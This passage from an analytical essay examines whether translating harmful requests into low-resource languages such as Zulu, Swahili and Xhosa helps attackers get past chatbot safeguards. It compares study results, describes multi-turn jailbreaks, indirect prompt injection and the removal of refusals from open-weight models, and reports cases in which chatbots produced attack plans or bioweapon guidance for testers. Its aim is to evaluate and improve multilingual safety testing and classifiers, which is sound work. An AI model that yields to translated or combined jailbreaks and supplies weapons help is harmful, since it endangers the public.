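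These requests rarely worked when sent as single messages. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of them in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but 17.4% of 47 requests is only about eight answers, and the differences between languages were small enough to be chance.

Marx and Dunaiski contrast these results with the 83.49% unsafe rate that Deng and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT in Swahili, and conclude that newer safeguards have made plain translation less effective. But the 83.49% must come from requests preceded by an English jailbreak, because ChatGPT's unsafe rate for plain requests averaged under 15% in the low-resource languages. The fall would be much smaller if both rates were for plain requests.

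Conversations of several messages worked far more often. Marx and Dunaiski took the 55 that translated best from a public collection of 537 conversations in which people had already got a model to produce something harmful, and replayed them message by message. In English, the share that ended in a harmful answer ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o-mini. The ranges were 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili.

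They also had native speakers of each language correct the opening message and then continue the conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting to the model's replies.

| Language | Replayed by a script (%) | Continued by a person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73 | 88.05 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35 | 89.39 |
| Swahili | 62.34 | 63.33 |
| Zulu | 49.09 | 61.74 |
| Xhosa | 45.71 | 58.02 |

Dana speaks only English, so she could adapt a conversation as she went in English but would have to rely on a machine in the other four languages. The relevant figures for her are therefore about 88% in English and between 46% and 69% in the others. The comparison is rough because the scripted averages cover all seven models, while the people tried only three. Still, English looks like a much better choice for this kind of attack.

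The design favours English, though. The conversations were in the collection because they had worked in English, and none had been developed in Zulu. Replaying them measures how well a known attack carries over to another model, not how often a beginner would succeed. Even the people who continued the conversations were working from the first five messages of a successful one. Their results also varied a lot, from 29% to 79% among the Zulu speakers.

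The low rates in Zulu and Xhosa don't show strong safeguards either, since the models often produced gibberish or irrelevant text in those languages, which Marx and Dunaiski attribute to the translations. Their filter kept only about one conversation in ten, so a typical conversation would translate worse than the ones they tested. Translation therefore probably weakens long attacks more than these figures indicate, which supports the substitution claim.

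Google's researchers saw a similar loss with indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something a model reads while working for a user, such as an email. These differ from jailbreaks because they aim to make the model act against its user, for example by leaking private data. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) took English injections that an automated search had developed against Gemini 2.0 and translated them into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation weakened 74% of them, especially the most successful ones, while some of the weaker ones became more effective.

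That pattern may have little to do with language. Once a search has tuned an attack to one model, almost any rewording is likely to make it less effective, while a poor attack has less effectiveness to lose. Shi and colleagues didn't test English rewordings for comparison. They used a version of Gemini without its added defences, and they describe the test as a baseline, not a systematic study. The test supports only the modest conclusion that an attacker who already has a good English attack should usually leave it in English.

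### What testers got out of chatbots in 2026

Several tests in 2026 show that people can get dangerous help from leading chatbots, apparently without translating anything. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that two produced plans for a mass-casualty bombing and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The prompts set off safeguards on all four, such as refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

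GAO consulted experts, checked the chatbots' plans through research and surveillance, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions some errors, including misplaced roads. None of the information was new, but GAO found that the chatbots could assemble it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

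GAO's summary doesn't name the language of the prompts, but the American investigators presumably wrote in English. Anthropic's reply to GAO also suggests this. According to Mascaro, the company accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, which doesn't require a second language. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings, and Google said GAO had tested earlier models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, so it can't show how often such an attempt would succeed.

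Researchers at Cisco did something similar for biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant.

Scientists have had the same experience. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a product before release, and that the chatbot explained to him how to plan a massacre. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the companies replied that safeguards are improving and that the tools don't give enough information to cause real-world harm. If they are right that the information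 is insufficient, the answers are of little use to an attacker in any language.

People outside such tests also get around safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described users who got around its biosecurity safeguards. Anthropic called them working scientists and didn't say they meant harm.

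The first half of the substitution claim, that jailbreaks in English exist, is true of the most widely used chatbots. The second half needs more evidence, because a given attacker may not be able to find and use a jailbreak that exists. GAO's investigators, Cisco's researchers and Relman were all either professional testers or experts in the subject, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Translating a request, by contrast, is quick and cheap, and the method is the same whatever the request.

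### A jailbreak that failed only in English

Another problem with the substitution claim is that attackers sometimes need both a jailbreak and a change of language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* includes results for two published jailbreaks, here called A and B, on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

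| Request sent | Sonnet 4, English (%) | Sonnet 4, Swahili (%) | GPT-4o, English (%) | GPT-4o, Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| With jailbreak A | 0.0 | 47.5 | 15.0 | 37.5 |
| With jailbreak B | 6.0 | 29.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 |

On Sonnet 4, translating a plain request into Swahili made no difference, and adding jailbreak A to an English request made the model stricter. Doing both raised the rate to 47.5%. An evaluation that tested translation and jailbreaks only separately would have missed this. The researchers report that Sonnet 4 usually resisted jailbreak A's tricks in English, and they suggest it recognised the prompts as an attack. Perhaps Anthropic had trained it against similar attacks mainly in English, so it didn't learn to spot them in other languages.

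The weakness also appeared in Chinese, a high-resource language, where Jailbreak A got unsafe answers to 45% of the requests. The result also held on another set of requests, the 520 in AdvBench, where the rate of unsafe answers was 0.19% in English and about 51% in Swahili.

GPT-4o is an example of how other languages can add risk even when jailbreaks work in English. Jailbreak B worked on between 44% and 65% of requests in all ten languages tested, so an attacker who had it would have gained almost nothing by switching from English to Swahili. But an attacker who had only jailbreak A would have more than doubled their success rate with the same switch. Even an attacker with both had a reason to look beyond English, because the best rate in English was 61%, while jailbreak A reached 82% in one of the other languages.

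These figures leave some doubt about how useful the answers were. GPT-4o graded the replies, and native speakers checked a sample in every language except Swahili. Only 28 of the 200 requests concern chemical or biological weapons. The paper prints only one successful attack on Sonnet 4, which produced a rather vague reply in Turkish about disabling the GPS tracker on a rental scooter. The study also tried only two jailbreaks, so another method might have worked on Sonnet 4 in English. The replayed conversations, after all, got harmful answers from the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku more than half the time.

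Translating a jailbreak into another language doesn't always make it more effective, as the role-play jailbreaks translated into Bengali showed. Neither attackers nor developers can assume they know in advance whether changing the language will help.

### Two attackers with different options

An example with invented numbers shows when the language gap adds risk. Suppose Dana has no working English jailbreak, but translating her requests gets her answers to 30% of them. Paul, who is more practised, has an English jailbreak that works 60% of the time, and translation would also work for him 30% of the time. Each of them uses whichever available method works best, and when the developer blocks a method, its success rate drops to zero.

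| What the developer closes | Paul (%) | Dana (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 |
| The language gap only | 60 | 0 |
| The English route only | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Closing the language gap stops Dana at once. It does nothing about Paul until the developer has also closed his English route, but then it matters just as much for him, because translation is what he would fall back on. For either attacker,

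risk added by the language gap = success with every route open − success with translation closed

This comes to 30 points for Dana. For Paul it is zero while his English method works and 30 points once it doesn't.

The zero depends on Paul using only one method per request. If he tried translation whenever his English method failed, and the two failed independently, he would get an answer 72% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.7). The language gap would then add 12 percentage points even with the English method available. Both figures would be lower if the two methods tended to fail on the same requests.

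Supporters of the substitution claim can reasonably reply that anyone who, like Dana, can't find an English jailbreak is unlikely to be able to build a weapon that kills thousands, so the attackers who matter are all like Paul. This is probably partly right, since a well-funded group can hire people who are good at both jailbreaking and laboratory work. But these are different skills, and a trained microbiologist who has never tried to jailbreak anything might be in Dana's position. That person is more worrying than a teenager who jailbreaks chatbots for fun but knows no microbiology.

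An attacker like Dana could also copy a jailbreak from a public website, as anyone could with the role-play prompt in 2023. She would then be in Paul's position until developers trained their models against that jailbreak. Developers can also train models against published translation attacks, so neither route is permanent.

Even if attackers like Paul account for most of the danger, the order of repairs makes a large difference. Suppose they account for nine-tenths of it and attackers like Dana for one-tenth. The weighted success rate starts at 57% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30). Closing the language gap first lowers it only to 54%. Closing the English route first lowers it to 30%, and closing the language gap after that removes the remaining 30 points, ten times the reduction it achieves when done first.

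This gives supporters a reasonable case for working on English jailbreaks first, but it doesn't show that the language gap adds no risk. If it did, the same reasoning would apply to every other weakness. Suppose a model has ten equally good English jailbreaks. Closing one doesn't stop an attacker who knows the other nine, so a developer who reasoned this way would never close any.

The example also suggests that the language gap matters most on models whose English defences are already strong. Sonnet 4 looks like such a model in the two-jailbreak test. It gave unsafe answers to at most 6% of the English requests, with or without a jailbreak, so an attacker who knew only those two methods had to switch languages to get many unsafe answers. If a model fails as readily in English as in other languages, switching languages helps an attacker little until the developer improves the English defences.

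### Models that anyone can download

Paul and Dana may not need to get past a company's safeguards. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run a copy on their own hardware. The developer can't suspend these users' accounts, force them to keep a classifier safeguard switched on, or take the copies back.

Refusals in such models tend to be easy to defeat in English. In the two-jailbreak test, the smaller version of Qwen2.5, a downloadable model, gave unsafe answers to 11.5% of plain English requests, and the larger version to 2.0%. Jailbreak A raised these rates to 99.0% and 99.5%. Changing the language could hardly raise them further, and it made the jailbreak less effective in nearly every case.

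People can also remove a downloadable model's refusals almost entirely, as researchers did in the studies of the refusal direction. According to AI Law Wiki, the House Homeland Security Committee let lawmakers try models with deactivated refusals at a closed-door demonstration in 2026. Dana could ask such a model her question in plain English, without a jailbreak.

Government testing may do little about this. The White House has been developing a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release, but officials told companies it would exclude open-weight models, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, which cites Reuters.

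The substitution claim is therefore close to correct for anything a downloadable model can do well. But, as with the fluency claim, the same reasoning would also make refusals in English pointless. A commercial chatbot's English safeguards are worth having only if the chatbot can give help that downloadable models can't, and a weak safeguard in Zulu makes that same help available to attackers.

The risk added by the language gap depends on how much better the commercial model's answers are than those of a downloadable model. Suppose a translated answer from the best commercial model is worth 70 to Dana, allowing for what it loses in translation, and she gets one half the time. Otherwise she uses a downloadable model whose answers are worth 60. The language gap then raises the expected value of her answer by 5 (half of 70 − 60). If the downloadable model's answers were worth only 20, the gap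 would add 25, and if they were worth 70 or more, it would add nothing.

The added risk is therefore greatest for the most capable commercial models, on tasks that no downloadable model can yet do, and it shrinks as downloadable models catch up. A gap in an old chatbot's safeguards may stop mattering within a year or two even if nobody fixes it. If its successor has the same gap, the new model's added abilities bring the risk back.

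## Do safeguards and safety tests cover the languages an attacker might choose?

To find out whether a new model refuses dangerous requests in Zulu, a developer has to test it in Zulu. Nobody can test every language in depth, so it is natural to start with the languages most customers use. That protects customers, but it works badly against someone like Dana, who can pick a language that few people speak.

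According to figures that Kanepajs and colleagues collected, the European Union's low-resource official languages are the mother tongue of 2.2 million people in the EU, out of about 422 million. A developer who divided 10,000 test requests among the official languages by number of speakers would use about 52 for all the low-resource languages combined, even though an attacker could send every request in one of them.

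Kanepajs and colleagues proposed that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report how well each model works in the EU's 24 official languages, but report how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in all natural languages. At first, developers would only have to disclose their results, because there was no agreed test on which to set a pass mark.

The researchers sent five leading models of 2024 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the 24 languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered harmful requests more often in languages with less web text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no clear pattern. The trial cost about $135 in usage fees, or a little over a dollar per model and language.

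In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing in a few high-priority languages, basic testing in others and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. Priority depends partly on the number of speakers, the presence of threat actors and the variety of scripts and language families. For jailbreak tests, however, the Forum wants broader coverage, because attackers can exploit a language that hardly anyone uses with the model. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, and public tests of dangerous biological, chemical and cyber capabilities are mostly in English.

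### Average scores and worst scores

A test that includes the right languages can still hide a gap if the tester averages the results. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* gives an example from an earlier comparison of models in ten languages. ChatGPT had a higher average harmlessness score than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 against 82.2. But ChatGPT's lowest score in any language was 62.6, compared with 70.1 for PaLM-2, so ChatGPT was more vulnerable to an attacker who could choose the language. The survey recommends reporting the worst score as well as the average.

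The worst score among many languages tends to overstate the model's true failure rate in that language, and the overstatement grows with the number of languages tested. Suppose a model fails on exactly 5% of harmful requests in each of 200 languages, and a developer tests 100 requests per language. By luck alone, the worst language would probably show a failure rate of 12% or more. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) show in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that this effect inflates the measured gap between the best- and worst-served languages, even when a system serves them all equally. A developer can correct for this by testing the worst languages again with new requests.

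### A joint test by nine governments and institutions

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test that Singapore's AI Safety Institute led. Public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The organisers wanted a mix of higher- and lower-resource languages and needed participants who spoke them fluently, so the list partly reflects which governments joined.

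The English test set had 699 requests about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. The participants used both human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 translations, and native speakers checked them. A third language model judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. Human annotators then reviewed the replies, and their verdict replaced the model's when they disagreed with it.

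On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Both models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, however, results in English were about 8% worse than in the best other language for one model and about 14% worse for the other.

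These results provide little evidence about weapons. The jailbreak requests tried to make the model ignore earlier instructions or reveal a password, and none of the five categories was specifically about chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. Some failures in the lower-resource languages may also have been misunderstandings, since irrelevant replies counted as failures too. The clearest finding about attacks is that translated jailbreak requests caused failures even in Japanese and Korean, so a developer can't limit jailbreak tests to lower-resource languages.

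The automatic judge did badly in some of the same languages. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge accepted a harmful reply because it opened with a warning. In Japanese, the disagreement rate was larger than the safety gap the test was meant to measure. Without human checks, the test would probably have made the models look safer than they were.

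Other evidence suggests that developers should check a judge in each new language before trusting it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which models' verdicts across languages had an average agreement of about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating judges separately for each language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a follow-up test of AI agents in nine languages, used two automatic judges alongside human annotators.

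Including speakers of a language on the team also doesn't ensure that they can test new models in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya's participants annotated the Kiswahili replies but didn't choose the models or define the measures. It found no record that they had the right to repeat the test.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Refusal training is only one layer of protection. A classifier safeguard can block an answer that the model was willing to give, so for a translated request

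chance of getting an answer = chance that the model answers × chance that the classifier misses it

If a model answers half of all dangerous requests in some language and the classifier misses 4% of those exchanges, an attacker using that language gets an answer 2% of the time. But the 4% has to come from tests in that language. If the classifier misses 4% in English but 80% in the attacker's language, the attacker would get an answer 40% of the time.

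The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, from the classifiers or from both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because the fix depends on which one failed. Most of the academic tests of open models measure the model alone, so they can't show how often a commercial product with classifiers would let the same answer through.

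There are good reasons to think classifiers could close the gap where refusal training doesn't. A classifier only has to recognise a dangerous subject, and its developer can train it on many languages without changing how the main model talks to ordinary users. It can also screen the answer as well as the request. Dana needs an answer that a public translator can turn into usable English. A developer could run the same translation and screen the English version, though this would add some computing and delay. A translation too poor for the classifier to recognise the subject may also be too poor for Dana to use.

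Translation can also be part of a safeguard's training. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects and had a language model generate examples of each. They then varied the examples by paraphrasing them, adding known jailbreaks and translating them between languages, sometimes in combination. They used these examples to train two classifiers. One screened requests, and the other scored each answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway through. Using more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers better at catching attacks, though the researchers held back some details of the method for security.

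In the developers' largest test of a prototype safeguard that used classifiers, about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions. But the prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, and refused only an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. The 95% figure combines many kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how well the system works in any particular language.

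Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker needs help with most of them. In their simplified model of a 50-step project, an attacker who gets full answers for 60% of the steps and partial answers for the rest is about 100,000 times less likely to succeed than one who always gets full answers. If a classifier failed to detect harmful content in one language, an attacker could get past it at every step by translating into that language.

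The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a first check that deserves testing in many languages. This check uses the main model's own activations, so it takes very little compute, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier that helps decide what to block. The system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in about 1,700 hours of attacks testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. But studies of open models have found that the signal of harm in a model's activations can be much weaker in low-resource languages. If the same were true here, some dangerous exchanges might never reach the stronger classifier. The main results aren't broken down by language, so they don't show whether this happens.

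A classifier can also block too much. Sharma and colleagues instructed one of their classifiers to flag any conversation it found completely unintelligible. This is a sensible defence against coded messages, but a classifier that handled a rare language poorly might block its speakers' harmless questions. Testers therefore need both harmless and harmful requests in each language.

### How well guard models handle many languages

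Some developers publish classifiers, often called guard models, that anyone can add to a model. Sabadin and colleagues report that PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, and that both rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Qwen3Guard covers far more languages than most safety tests do, but it may not work equally well in all of them.

Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. They used pairs of similar-looking messages, one harmful and one harmless, such as a slur used as an attack and the same word used with affection. The systems did worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best and worst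 languages grew.

Recognising hateful messages takes more cultural knowledge than recognising requests about weapons. A request for help making a nerve agent means much the same thing in any culture, and a classifier may recognise it from a few technical terms. The results are a reason to test guard models in each language, but they don't show that the models would miss a translated weapons request.

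Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*. They trained a small detector on jailbreaks and harmless prompts in 11 languages, so that prompts with the same intention would have similar internal representations in any language. In languages it hadn't seen in training, the detector averaged 97.1% on F1, a score lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms. That suggests a classifier can protect languages for which its developer has no examples. However, the detector learned to recognise jailbreak prompts, so it may miss Dana's translated request, which contains no role-play or other trick. The training set was also small, with about 3,500 prompts, and kept only translations that preserved the original meaning and effect, which Dana's translator would often fail to do.

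### What developers publish about their own models

By 2025, few developers had described safety work in languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* examined 24 leading models with technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five reports mentioned both safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Of the academic safety papers from 2024 in the survey, 118 studied only English and 35 covered any other language. About half of the English-only papers in the whole survey did not name the language they studied.

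Classifiers have since become more important to what developers release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company offers Fable 5.1 to the public with added safeguards that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. When the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 caught a query, a less capable model answered it. If safeguards like these worked less well in some language, an attacker could translate a request into that language and gain access to abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

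The card also says the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and it includes two multilingual tests of ability. Such tests help identify languages in which an attacker would get good answers, but testers have to measure refusals separately.

Overall refusal rates can hide a gap between languages, just as average harmlessness scores can. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a hypothetical model that refused 95% of requests in English and only 25% in a rare language would also score 91.5% if the rare language made up 5% of the test. Tests of ability can't supply the missing refusal rates for each language. When OpenAI tested its open guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in 14 languages, it measured how well the model answered questions in a chat, and noted that this did not directly assess how well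 the model classified content.

Outside testers add some coverage. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) evaluated models from several companies and included tests in 18 languages.

Developers have a good reason not to publish refusal rates for each language, since attackers could use them to choose which language to try. The Frontier Model Forum wants testers to report results by language and type of harm, but also to keep sensitive items private. A developer could give government testers the full results and tell the public how many languages it tested and what the worst score was, without naming the language.

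### How many languages are enough?

One argument for limiting coverage is the number of languages an attacker could use. There are more than 7,000, and Kanepajs and colleagues point out that people can also mix them, which could create millions more combinations. They concede that this could make exhaustive external testing infeasible.

The Frontier Model Forum says that a good test of weapons risks needs people who know both the technical field and the language being tested, and there may be very few chemical weapons experts who are native speakers of Hmong. Every translator, translation service and annotation platform that handles the test material also adds a chance that dangerous information will leak, and export controls can restrict who may see this information. A developer might reasonably prefer to use its experts' time on English jailbreaks, which more attackers are likely to try.

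These are good arguments against testing every language in depth, but a test for translation attacks can be much narrower. Dana can use only languages that her translator supports and that the model handles well enough to give a useful answer. Google's paid service covered 77 low-resource languages in 2023, far more than the joint test's ten but far fewer than 7,000.

The uplift studies that the Frontier Model Forum recommends are expensive because they need experts and human participants. For English-speaking attackers, however, a developer can run one such study in English and then measure only refusals and loss of accuracy in each other language.

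The Frontier Model Forum also recommends measuring uplift against what is available on the web in each target language. That makes sense for attackers who read the language, but a baseline from the Zulu-language web would exaggerate Dana's gain.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against relying only on machine-translated benchmarks and recommends that native speakers carry out adversarial tests. It also suggests varying the fluency of the test requests, which would cover both native speakers and people like Dana.

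A developer could begin by asking harmless technical questions in every language that public translators support, then set aside the languages in which the translated answers are useless. This step needs no dangerous material or weapons experts. In the remaining languages, a small automatic test would be enough to find a large gap. If a model answered 3% of harmful requests in some language, a test of 100 varied requests would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At the prices Kanepajs and colleagues paid in 2024, sending 200 requests to one model in each of 200 languages would have cost about $220. Larger models, longer answers and human checks would raise the cost, but the developer would need scarce experts only for the languages in which the first results looked bad.

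The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, including in the languages it had set aside, because a more capable model may give useful answers in them.
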